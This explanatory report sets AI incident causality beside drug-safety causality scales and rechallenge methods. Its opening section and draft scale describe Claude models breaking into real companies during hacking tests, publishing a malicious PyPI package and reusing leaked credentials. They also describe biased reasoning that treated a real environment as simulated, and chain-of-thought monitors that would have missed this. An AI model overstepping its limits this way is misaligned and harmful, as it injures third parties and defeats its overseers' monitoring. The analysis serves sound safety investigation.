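# Causality assessment in drug safety and climate science, and its use on AI incidents

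## What is disputed when an AI incident is blamed on misalignment?

Causality assessment means judging whether a suspected cause produced a particular harm. Drug-safety assessors do it when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, and climate scientists do a version of it when a heatwave occurs in a warming climate. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same kind of question after an *incident*, an event in which an AI system did or nearly did harm, whatever the cause. They have to judge whether the harm came from the system's own dispositions or from something else, such as confusion, a bad instruction or a faulty test environment. In the summer of 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave two different answers to that question about the same events.

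### The four incidents

Anthropic makes the Claude family of AI models. It tests their hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model is given a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to retrieve hidden information, called the flag. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, a competitor, disclosed that several of its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations.

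The exercises all came from one outside contractor, Irregular. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration. The prompts also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, attacked the same real company in four runs. The company happened to share a name with the fictional target, which the model was having trouble reaching. The model got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data, which was the most serious impact that Anthropic found in July. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

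During its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for the fictional firm's staff to install a software package that did not exist. The model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It spent most of its session working towards publishing the package, including a failed attempt to find money for a phone number. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials leaked from that system to enter the company's database.

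The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Partway through the test, the test environment shut down the model's target machine because 24 hours had passed. The model searched for the machine and reached the internet. It reasoned at length about whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then broke into an unrelated organisation's systems, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

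On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its July review had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally broke its own target, tried eight times to quit the task but found no way to, and then took over a third party's machine, believing it was part of the exercise. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. In October, Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reported more incidents, which the company rated as having minimal real-world impact.

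### Two readings of the same transcripts

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds a model and runs the test. Anthropic's case was reasonable. A capture-the-flag exercise instructs the model to attack an outside system, and such exercises often contain realistic detail, so a realistic target does not clearly show that something has gone wrong. Claude reached the internet by an open path, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown vulnerability to get out. Anthropic also saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, but added that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed.

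A month later the account had changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents, and a separate one that the UK AI Security Institute had reported, to both a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic called these issues *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. It judged the behaviour misaligned and more severe than any similar behaviour in its earlier reports, but not a new kind of failure.

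In September Anthropic withdrew its July claim that Claude had attacked real systems because Claude took them for part of a simulation. Its evidence had been the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and attributed the error to its wish to disclose quickly. It still found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment, and it still believed that the incidents would not have happened on properly isolated machines.

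Treating a chain of thought as testimony is risky because the text can leave things out and because the model may not have access to the reasons it acted. Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read the chain of thought for signs of sabotage or egregious recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Even so, Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, since researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That seems defensible if the verdict also rests on other evidence.

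The change of method also changed which model looked worst. In July it was Opus 4.7, the only model that had recognised a real target and carried on. By September it was Mythos 5, whose stated belief that it was in a simulation had earlier counted in its favour. The July report had also presented it as somewhat reassuring that the internal research model stopped unprompted. But when Anthropic reran that model from the point where it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

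### The letter to Congress

Members of Congress also asked about causes. On 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of them in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. He quoted its account of Mythos 5, which had recognised that publishing the package would be an attack if the environment were real and had "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Casar wrote that the members had asked Anthropic for evidence from outside the transcripts to rule out exactly this possibility, that a model had reasoned its way past its own correct conclusion.

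Anthropic went further in a letter to Congress, describing the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The quotation comes from a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi. Calvin says the company later walked the letter back. He does not date the letter, and Casar's September letter does not quote the sentence, so it is unclear whether Anthropic wrote it before or after its own assessment of 9 September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin at length and, according to the newsletter's summary, accepted that the matter could have been handled better.

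Read literally, the sentence is less false than it sounds, because Anthropic's September assessment did not find misaligned *goals* either. But Anthropic also counts biased reasoning and recklessness as misalignment, and neither is a goal. A member of Congress who read only the letter would have concluded that little was wrong with the models.

### Cause, misalignment and mistake

To say that one thing caused another is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause (the *counterfactual baseline*). Anthropic makes this kind of comparison when it claims that isolated machines would have prevented the incidents, and hardly anyone would contest that. The matching claim about misalignment is that a model which weighed the evidence fairly and took more care would have stopped. This is much harder to check, because nobody has a copy of Mythos 5 that lacks only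 the bias. Anthropic instead reran the model from points in the transcript with the evidence altered. A model can also continue the same text differently on different runs, so the comparison is between two probabilities, and a cause is whatever made the event more likely.

More than one cause can pass this test. A house fire may need both a spark and dry timber, and removing either would have prevented it. The misconfiguration and the misalignment may likewise both have been necessary, so proving that one was necessary does not rule out the other. The phrase "rather than" in the letter to Congress implies that only one of them can be a cause, which need not be true.

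Claims about a kind of event also differ from claims about one event, a distinction lawyers call general and specific causation. "Mythos 5 is prone to reckless actions" is a claim about a tendency, and Anthropic has evidence for it. In a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. "Recklessness produced the PyPI upload" is a claim about one event, and the 80% rate makes it more plausible but doesn't prove it.

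*Misalignment*, in the broad sense, is a disposition of an AI system that departs from what its developers or users intend. In a narrower sense, the system must also know that it is acting against their intent. A *mistake* is a harmful action that the system took without realising it was harmful or unwanted. Under the broad definition, an action can be both a mistake and a product of misalignment, just as a driver may fail to see a cyclist because he never checks his mirrors. The narrow definition makes the two mutually exclusive, so the classification depends on what the system knew.

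The two uses of "misalignment" lead to different conclusions about the PyPI incident. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but it then talked itself into being fairly confident that the internet was simulated. Under Anthropic's broader use, the way it reached that conclusion is itself the fault. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate instances of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's chain of thought clearly made that judgment at about 1% of its actions. The model was able to read the evidence correctly but misread it in a way that let it continue the task.

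None of this shows that the model knew. The evidence that bears on knowledge is weaker, and some of it is odd:

- Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to the upload, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did.
- The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came with a promise that the reply was a private note, and in 13% otherwise.
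- At 44 of the 234 actions where the chain of thought explicitly mentioned a simulation, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into plain language gave a reading that the environment was real. Such tools can invent things, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

The first result fits a model that knew and later hid what it knew, but it fits equally well a model that had a doubt and lost it along the way. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, although it gives reasons to question whether the stated belief was entirely genuine. The incident is therefore misalignment in the broad sense, but misalignment in the narrow sense is unproven. Someone who insists on the narrow sense could still call it a mistake without disputing any of Anthropic's measurements.

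Opus 4.7's error was instead about permission. It correctly identified its target as real but assumed that the target was in scope, which the prompt had left open. That is reckless by Anthropic's standard but a mistake by the narrow one. The incident with the early Opus 4.6 looks most like a plain mistake. SC Media reports that only 1% of the model's reasoning blocks mentioned the possibility that the machine belonged to an unrelated third party, and that the model never called this likely when questioned later. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, though it still objects to the model's disregard for the possibility of real harm.

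### Two fields that judge single events

Drug safety assessors have dealt with disputed single cases for decades. When a patient develops liver damage after taking a new medicine, the cause may be the medicine, a virus or another drug, or the damage may have been coming anyway. Assessors call any harm that follows a drug an *adverse event*, and harm that the drug caused an *adverse reaction*. To decide whether an event was also a reaction, many use a *causality scale*, a fixed set of questions or categories for grading how likely it is that the drug was responsible. Much like an AI incident report, their evidence usually consists of one case and an incomplete record, with no control group.

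Climate scientists used to say that no single storm or heatwave could be blamed on global warming, since extreme weather occurs in any climate. From the early 2000s, some of them began instead to estimate how much more likely warming had made an event of a given severity. They simulate the climate as it is and a climate without human influence, and compare how often such an event occurs in each. Nobody can observe the second climate, so the counterfactual baseline has to come from a computer model. The result is a change in odds, which is a weaker claim than "warming caused the event" but can be checked and disputed with numbers.

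Nobody appears to have published work that applies either field's methods to claims of misalignment. There seems to be no causality scale for judging whether misalignment caused an incident, and no calculation of how much a model's disposition raised the odds of a particular incident. Such work could exist under another name, because the fields share little vocabulary. The closest practice is Anthropic's rerunning of transcripts with one thing changed, which resembles a doctor stopping a suspect medicine to see whether the symptoms go away.

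## How do drug-safety assessors grade a single case, and do they agree?

Drug-safety assessors usually grade a single case with one of two tools. The WHO-UMC system sorts cases into six categories by guided judgement, while the Naranjo scale adds up points from ten questions. Both draw on much the same evidence: when the event began, whether it stopped after the patient came off the drug (dechallenge), whether it returned when the patient took the drug again (rechallenge), and what else could have caused it.

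### The WHO-UMC categories

WHO-UMC stands for the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, its partner in Sweden for international drug monitoring. Their 2018 guidance set out these conditions. A case should reasonably meet all the conditions for its category.

| Category | What the case must show |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no disease or other drug can explain the event; a plausible response to withdrawal; a specific, recognised type of event; a satisfactory rechallenge, if necessary |
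| Probable or likely | Reasonable timing; another cause is unlikely; a reasonable response to withdrawal; no need for a rechallenge |
| Possible | Reasonable timing; disease or another drug could also explain the event; information on withdrawal may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable; disease or other drugs offer plausible explanations |
| Conditional or unclassified | The assessor needs more data, or is still examining it |
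| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or verify it |

The line between certain and probable depends partly on small differences in wording. A certain case needs "plausible" timing, which means that there is a positive argument, from pharmacology or pathology, for the drug's involvement. A probable case needs only "reasonable" timing, which is any timing that isn't unreasonable. A certain case also needs a distinctive event, such as anaphylaxis (a sudden, severe allergic reaction) straight after a dose of a drug that the patient had taken before. A less distinctive event can never count as certain, even if it comes back on rechallenge (when the patient is given the drug again).

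Most reports end up as possible or probable, so the assessor starts with whichever of these seems right, checks whether the case meets its conditions, and moves up or down a category if it doesn't. WHO-UMC warns that the result cannot prove a connection between drug and event, or measure how much the drug contributed.

### The Naranjo scale and an invented patient

In 1981 Naranjo, Busto and colleagues in Toronto published a more mechanical method in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*. The assessor answers ten questions, each with fixed points for yes and no, and zero for "do not know". Totals can run from −4 to 13. A total of 9 or more means the drug is a definite cause, 5 to 8 a probable one, 1 to 4 a possible one, and 0 or less a doubtful one.

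Suppose a 54-year-old woman starts a new drug for high blood pressure. Three weeks later her skin turns yellow, and blood tests confirm liver injury. Her doctor stops the drug, and her liver recovers over the next month. The drug's leaflet lists liver injury as a side effect. But shortly before she fell ill, she travelled in a region where hepatitis E, a viral liver infection, is common, and nobody tested her for it. She has never taken a similar drug, and her doctor does not give her this one again.

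The points below follow LiverTox, an online reference work on drug-induced liver injury from the US National Institutes of Health.

| Question | Yes | No | This patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Yes, on the leaflet: +1 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes: +2 |
| 3. Did it improve after the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antagonist? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
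| 4. Did it reappear when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Do not know: 0 |
| 5. Are there other causes that could have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 | Do not know: 0 |
| 6. Did it reappear when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Do not know: 0 |
| 7. Did tests find the drug in blood or other fluids at toxic levels? | +1 | 0 | Do not know: 0 |
| 8. Did it get worse on a higher dose, or better on a lower one? | +1 | 0 | Do not know: 0 |
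| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| 10. Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 | 0 | Yes, blood tests: +1 |

Her total is 5, which makes the drug a "probable" cause, but a WHO-UMC assessor would probably rate it only "possible". The timing and the recovery after withdrawal are both reasonable for the drug. However, she was not tested for hepatitis E, which might explain the illness just as well, and also the recovery, since the infection usually clears without treatment. The ratings differ because question 5 gives zero points when nobody has finished looking for other causes, whereas a WHO-UMC assessor has to treat a credible alternative explanation as still open.

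If a hepatitis test came back positive, her Naranjo score would fall by only one point, to 4, and the drug would still be a possible cause. She would keep her points for timing, recovery and blood tests, although the virus would account for all three. A WHO-UMC assessor could grade the same case as unlikely, because the virus would now be a more likely cause than the drug.

If the test were negative and other causes were ruled out too, her score would rise to 7, and the drug would be a probable cause under both methods. But the instructions in LiverTox also allow a "yes" to question 4 without rechallenge, if the link between drug and reaction is well known and a second exposure would be unsafe or unethical. A rater who answered "yes" on that basis would reach a score of 9, which counts as definite. A WHO-UMC assessor would probably still not call the case certain, because liver injury has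 many causes and isn't specific to one drug.

### The scale's first test

Naranjo's group built the scale because experts disagreed so much without one. Two physicians and four pharmacists independently judged 63 suspected reactions sampled from case reports in five medical journals. In the first round they used the conventional labels of definite, probable, possible and doubtful, with short definitions. Six weeks later they judged the same cases again, in a new order, using the scale's ten questions.

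The researchers measured agreement with *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − p꜀) / (1 − p꜀)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p꜀ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. Kappa is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they agree on every case. If two raters agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.5.

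With the conventional labels, kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.21 to 0.40 according to the paper's abstract, or to 0.37 according to its results section. With the scale, kappa ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, and raw agreement between pairs rose to 83–92%. The raters judged the cases a third time four months later, and the improvement held. Three hospital physicians who used the scale on 28 other cases gave similar scores.

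This was a large improvement, but the study design probably exaggerated it somewhat. Every rater used the scale second, so practice could explain some of the gain, although the third round and the separate group of physicians make it less likely to be the main reason. A bigger concern is that the 63 cases came from published reports. Doctors tend to publish cases with a clear story and usually include the details an assessor needs, while an ordinary hospital file often contains much less information.

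### Later tests

Most later studies found much less agreement. LiverTox cites one in which two reviewers graded 225 suspected liver injuries. They agreed on 45% of cases with the Naranjo scale and on 72% with RUCAM, a scale designed for liver injury. LiverTox points out that the Naranjo questions lack details that matter for liver injury, such as the expected time to onset and a list of diagnoses to exclude.

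In *Evaluation of the Reproducibility of the Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale* (2014), Liang, Borgundvaag and colleagues gave four raters 24 published case reports with the original Naranjo scores hidden. All four raters matched the published score in only five reports.

*Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017) compared ten methods on 44 suspected reactions from a Brazilian hospital. The raters were a pharmacist with eight years of experience and three final-year pharmacy students, who received 12 hours of training. The highest kappa among all four raters was 0.36, for both the WHO-UMC system and a very simple method that mainly considers whether the patient's condition could explain the reaction instead.

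In *Causality assessment of adverse drug reactions by applying a global introspection method* (2021), de Menezes, Silva and colleagues had a nurse, a pharmacist and a physician at another Brazilian hospital apply the WHO-UMC system to 90 potential reactions. All three had experience with drug safety and had attended a training session. They chose the same category in 19% of cases, and kappa was 0.096, which is barely better than chance.

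*Inter-rater reliability of the assessment of adverse drug reactions*, however, reported high agreement between physicians and pharmacists on causality in hospitalised older patients. They had trouble agreeing on how severe or preventable a reaction was.

Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011) made the best-known attempt to improve the Naranjo scale in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*. They had found several of the scale's questions a poor fit for children admitted to hospital. They dropped the placebo question, since doctors rarely give placebos outside trials, and reworded the question about other causes because it was hard to answer "no". They also replaced the points with a flowchart. Seven of the developers then tested the tool themselves. On the first 40 cases, they agreed with each other about as well as they did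 using the Naranjo scale, but on 40 new cases their agreement was clearly better.

That advantage did not appear with a different group of raters. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, tested the Liverpool tool against the WHO-UMC system on 48 cases from South African hospitals. Four raters assessed each case, with two randomly assigned to each method. Pairs agreed exactly on 46% of cases with the Liverpool tool and 71% with WHO-UMC. The comparison may have slightly favoured WHO-UMC, because all four raters knew its general style of judgement and none had used the Liverpool tool before.

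| Study | Raters and cases | Naranjo kappa | WHO-UMC kappa | Liverpool kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues | 6 raters, 63 published reports | 0.69–0.86 | – | – |
| Liver-injury study in LiverTox | 2 raters, 225 cases | 0.17 | – | – |
| Gallagher and colleagues, first set | 7 raters, 40 cases | 0.45 | – | 0.48 |
| Gallagher and colleagues, published reports | 7 raters, 37 cases | – | – | 0.43 |
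| Gallagher and colleagues, new set | 7 raters, 40 cases | 0.44 | – | 0.60 |
| Liang and colleagues | 4 raters, each against the published grade, 24 reports | 0.12–0.61 | – | – |
| Varallo and colleagues | 4 raters, 44 cases | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Mouton and colleagues | 4 raters, 2 per case and method, 48 cases | – | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| de Menezes and colleagues | 3 raters, 90 cases | – | 0.096 | – |

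These figures are only roughly comparable because the studies used different versions of kappa. Some versions give partial credit when two grades are close, such as "probable" and "possible". Partial credit raises the Liverpool tool's kappa in the South African study from 0.27 to 0.45.

### Why the results vary so much

Missing information is one reason for low scores and for disagreement between raters. A patient whose file has nothing on rechallenge, placebo, blood levels, dose changes or earlier reactions can score at most 7 on the Naranjo scale, and a definite rating requires 9. Gallagher and colleagues saw this problem in children who developed fever and a low white-cell count each time they received chemotherapy. Every investigator considered these reactions definite, but the scores fell short of 9. Raters also have to guess more when information is missing, and they guess differently.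 Liang's group recommended that case reports include all the pertinent details.

Answering fixed questions also takes a good deal of judgement. In the 1981 study, the question about other causes produced the most disagreement, and pharmacists were more likely than physicians to answer "I do not know". The questions on other causes, timing and rechallenge have the widest range of points, from −1 to +2. According to Belhekar, Taur and Munshi, an earlier comparison of six methods found that they disagreed on timing, drug withdrawal and alternative causes.

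Individual raters also have their own habits. In the South African study, one rater favoured "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely", whichever tool they used. One pharmacist gave seven of the nine positive answers to one question in the Liverpool flowchart. In de Menezes's study, the nurse used only the "probable" and "possible" categories. The physician attributed ten reactions to morphine and graded five of them "certain", while the nurse graded none of her ten morphine cases "certain".

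Kappa also depends on how varied the cases are. In *A study of agreement between the Naranjo algorithm and WHO-UMC criteria*, Belhekar, Taur and Munshi (2014) had one assessor grade 913 reactions by both methods. The two grades differed in only 4.9% of cases, yet kappa was 0.143, which they describe as poor agreement. The assessor had graded 99.2% of cases as possible with the Naranjo scale and 93.9% with WHO-UMC. Assigning "possible" at random at those rates would produce about 93% agreement (0.992 × 0.939), so the observed 95% is only slightly better than chance. Both methods put almost every case in the same category, which makes them poor at telling cases apart. In four earlier comparisons listed in the paper, the two methods disagreed in 31% to 84.9% of cases.

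The same effect may explain part of the gap between the two WHO-UMC results of 0.61 and 0.096. The South African cases ranged from definite to unlikely, whereas 78% of the Brazilian grades were possible or probable. The effect can't explain the whole gap, because raw agreement, which isn't corrected for chance, was also lower in Brazil. Pairs of raters there gave the same grade in 24% to 53% of cases, compared with 71% in South Africa. The raters' professional backgrounds probably mattered too, as de Menezes and colleagues suggest.

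### Agreement without a gold standard

High agreement would not prove that the grades are right. Naranjo and colleagues wrote, "The observers could agree among themselves, but they could also all be wrong." Checking accuracy would require cases in which the true cause is known, and no test can establish the cause of most adverse events.

Naranjo's group tested the scale indirectly, by comparing the raters' grades with the consensus of three experts and the scale's scores with those from another published method. Agreement was good in both comparisons. But the three experts had co-written the paper, and the other method relies on similar evidence, so a shared error would have gone unnoticed. Events that definitely had another cause did receive negative scores, which is better evidence, although assessors least need a scale for such clear cases.

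An early draft of the Liverpool tool graded 85% of assessments as definite. Its developers, Gallagher's group, thought this was too high and changed the flowchart. They kept revising the tool, through drafts with kappas as low as 0.13, until they agreed among themselves that it was satisfactory. On the first 40 cases, the final version graded 45% of assessments as definite, compared with 3% for the Naranjo scale. Agreement among the raters was almost the same with both tools, so kappa can't be used to decide which is closer to the truth. Gallagher's group also complained that nobody had justified the Naranjo scale's weights or score bands.

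### Language models as assessors

Researchers have started to test whether language models can do this grading. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 and smaller versions of each on 337 drug–adverse event pairs from reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. Three experts had graded the same pairs by the WHO-UMC system, and the study used their majority verdict as the standard. Kappa between model and experts ranged from 0.368 to 0.641, depending on the model and the prompt.

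The best-performing setup did well on pairs that the experts had graded as "probable" or "unlikely". It also did well on "certain", but only five pairs had that grade. It did badly on "possible", with an F1 score of 0.293 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms). This is a serious weakness because possible cases are common in practice and are often where an assessor most wants help.

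The models' answers agreed more closely across repeated runs than they did with the experts' answers. Kappa across five runs of the same model and prompt ranged from 0.730 to 0.915. A model can therefore repeatedly give an answer that experts reject, so developers who use models to grade AI incidents should not treat repeatability as a sign of accuracy.

The experts agreed with each other unusually well, with a kappa of 0.762, but only after some preparation. They failed their first pilot, discussed how to interpret the criteria, and passed a second pilot before grading the main set. Such discussion seems to improve agreement and takes little effort. It doesn't guarantee better judgements, since the experts may only have settled on the same convention.

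Smaller models did worse. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models adapted to medical text, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on 150 reports. The best combination used the Naranjo scale and matched the human classification in 64% of cases. The models did poorly on timing and alternative causes, and often gave irrelevant answers. The study's two human assessors agreed on every question for all 150 reports, which is so far from the other results that it is hard to treat them as fully independent.

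### A draft scale for AI incidents

A causality scale for AI incidents could use the same format. The one below is an untested illustration with arbitrary points. It grades the claim that misalignment in the broad sense contributed to a harmful action. "Unknown" scores zero, but the rater also has to report the number of unknowns, because a Naranjo total doesn't show it.

| Question | Yes | No | Can a rater answer it from the transcript? |
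|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the model's instructions forbid the action? | +1 | 0 | Yes, if the transcript includes all the instructions |
| 2. Before the action, did the model have clear evidence that it could do real harm? | +1 | −1 | Mostly, but raters may disagree about what is clear |
| 3. Did the chain of thought mention that possibility before the action? | +1 | 0 | Yes |
| 4. Could a bad instruction, a faulty test environment or missing information explain the action without any misalignment? | −1 | +1 | Partly; the rater also needs the environment's settings and logs |
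| 5. Has the same model acted similarly in other tasks? | +1 | 0 | No; this takes records of other runs |
| 6. If investigators correct the suspected misunderstanding and rerun the model, does it still take the action? | +1 | −1 | No; this takes resampling |
| 7. Did the model hide the action or report it falsely? | +1 | 0 | Often, though some concealment may show only in outside logs |

A total of 5 or more would make misalignment a probable cause, 2 to 4 a possible one, and 1 or less a doubtful one. Three or more unknowns would leave the case unclassified. The scale has no "definite" category because nobody has a set of incidents with known causes to check one against. It also does not grade misalignment in the narrow sense, because an earlier thought about harm does not prove that the model still expected harm when it acted.

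Mythos 5's PyPI upload is a reasonable test case. The prompt did not explicitly forbid the action (0). Separate instances of the model judged that most of the evidence pointed to a real system (+1), and the model had mentioned in its chain of thought that the upload could be a real attack (+1). The model also took severely harmful actions in a simulated exercise (+1), and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment (0). The subtotal is 3, with the rerun question marked unknown.

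Question 4 is harder. A rater who accepted Anthropic's July account, in which the company mainly blamed the test setup, would answer yes and get a total of 2, while a rater who accepted the September account would answer no and get 4. Both totals mean "possible", but a yes to the rerun question would raise them to 3 and 5, which fall in different categories. Naranjo's raters disagreed most over the same kind of question, so anyone using such a scale should have raters practise on question 4 and compare their answers before they grade real incidents.

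## What does removing a suspected cause show, in a patient or in a model?

The draft scale's question about rerunning a model copies a routine step in drug safety, the dechallenge, in which the patient stops taking the medicine. A dechallenge is positive if the adverse event then goes away and negative if it persists. In a rechallenge, the patient takes the medicine again, and the result is positive if the event returns and negative if it does not.

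A positive rechallenge is stronger evidence than a positive dechallenge, and earns two points on the Naranjo scale instead of one. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* (Hammad, Afsar and colleagues, 2023) calls it one of the strongest kinds of evidence in drug safety, provided that doctors have confirmed the diagnosis. Many illnesses go away by themselves, so recovery after stopping a drug may be a coincidence. Coincidence is much less likely if the illness comes back just after the patient restarts the drug.

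### What can mislead an assessor

The most common mistake is to credit the withdrawal for a recovery that would have happened anyway. The patient with suspected hepatitis E would probably have recovered even if her doctor had not stopped the new drug. Hammad and colleagues also warn about illnesses that come and go in cycles, and about patients who are treated for the event itself, since nobody can tell whether the treatment or the withdrawal helped them.

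Patients may also stop several drugs at once. *Correlation versus Causation?* examined 226 reports of liver problems in people taking the painkiller flupirtine. In 32 of these reports, the patient improved after stopping the drug, but the report had no information about other medicines. These patients had probably been taking other painkillers too, and may have recovered because they stopped all of them.

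A negative dechallenge can also mislead. If a drug has permanently damaged a patient's hearing, stopping the drug will not restore it. Stopping a drug can also cause new symptoms, which an assessor could mistake for the original event. *Reporting patterns of adverse drug withdrawal events using individual case safety reports* found that 15.9% of the reports of such withdrawal events in the US database involved a hospital stay.

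A negative rechallenge does not rule out a drug as the cause either. The patient may have become tolerant to it, or may have received a smaller dose the second time. *Drug induced pancreatitis*, a review of case reports, found eight patients whose pancreas did not become inflamed again when they restarted the suspect drug. Other case reports had implicated seven of those eight drugs.

### Why rechallenge is rare

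Rechallenge means deliberately risking a second injury. *Correlation versus Causation?* argues that doctors should attempt it after a liver reaction only if the patient has a serious disease, needs the drug and has no alternative. Only 14 of the 226 flupirtine reports gave the outcome of a rechallenge, and most of those rechallenges happened because patients had restarted the drug without medical supervision. The problem came back or got worse in 13 of the 14.

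Cancer patients sometimes restart a drug suspected of harming them because they have no good alternative. *The Role of the Lymphocyte Transformation Test in Immune-Related Adverse Events* describes eight patients who restarted drugs that stimulate the immune system against tumours. All eight had another immune reaction, and four of these were severe. Some of the reactions differed in type from the first, so not all were positive rechallenges in the strict sense.

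Most databases therefore hold far more evidence from withdrawal than from rechallenge. *Suspected cutaneous adverse drug reactions reported with traditional medicines* found that the reaction improved after withdrawal in 1,836 reports (52.1% of the total) and returned after rechallenge in ten (0.3%).

Doctors also need to define what counts as a return. *Rechallenge after anti-tuberculosis drug-induced liver injury in a high HIV prevalence cohort* required one of two blood markers of liver injury to double. A panel of four specialists then decided which of the patient's drugs, if any, was responsible.

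### A man who took semaglutide twice

*Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* (Alanazi and Alanazi, 2026) describes a rechallenge that doctors planned and the patient agreed to in writing. The patient was a 54-year-old man with no psychiatric history who took semaglutide tablets for diabetes. His doctors measured his mood with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depression from 0 to 27.

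| Week | Semaglutide | Antidepressants | PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts 3 mg a day | No | 3 |
| 4 | Goes up to 7 mg | No | 5 |
| 6 | 7 mg | No | 18 |
| 8 | 7 mg | Starts two | 16 |
| 12 | 7 mg | Yes | 6 |
| 16 | Stops | Yes | 5 |
| 18 | Restarts at 3 mg | Yes | 5 |
| 21 | 3 mg | Yes | 12 |
| 22 | Goes up to 7 mg | Yes | 12 |
| 24 | Stops for good | Yes | 17 |
| 28 | None | Yes | 4 |

His first recovery is no evidence that semaglutide caused his depression, because he recovered on antidepressants while still taking 7 mg. Stopping the drug at week 16 also showed little, since he was already well. The second stop is more useful because his score fell from 17 to 4 in four weeks while he stayed on the same antidepressants, although depression can also lift by itself.

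The relapse in between is the best evidence in the case, but it has problems. Semaglutide has a half-life of about a week, so roughly a quarter of the drug was still in his body after a two-week break. This is why Alanazi and Alanazi call the rechallenge "supportive rather than confirmatory", even though their title says it confirmed the recurrence. By week 21, however, only about 3% of the amount from before the break would have remained. A bigger problem is that his score had already reached 12 by then, on the dose that had caused no trouble the first time. Either the lower dose was now enough to make him ill, or the relapse had begun for another reason. He also knew he was taking the drug again, and his doctors had warned him that the depression might return, which could have affected his mood.

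The case scored 7 on the Naranjo scale, which makes semaglutide a probable cause, and the WHO-UMC grade was also "probable". A better test would be to return the man to week 18 a hundred times and give him the drug in only half of the repeats. That is impossible with a patient, but researchers can rerun a language model from the same point many times, with the suspected cause present in only half of the runs.

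### Withdrawing the innocent explanation

*Resampling* means running a model again from a chosen point in a recorded transcript. To test a suspected cause, investigators cut the transcript shortly before the harmful action, change one thing in the model's input and let the model continue. They repeat this many times and compare how often the action occurs with and without the change. In Anthropic's longer replays, another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems, so the replayed actions could not cause real harm.

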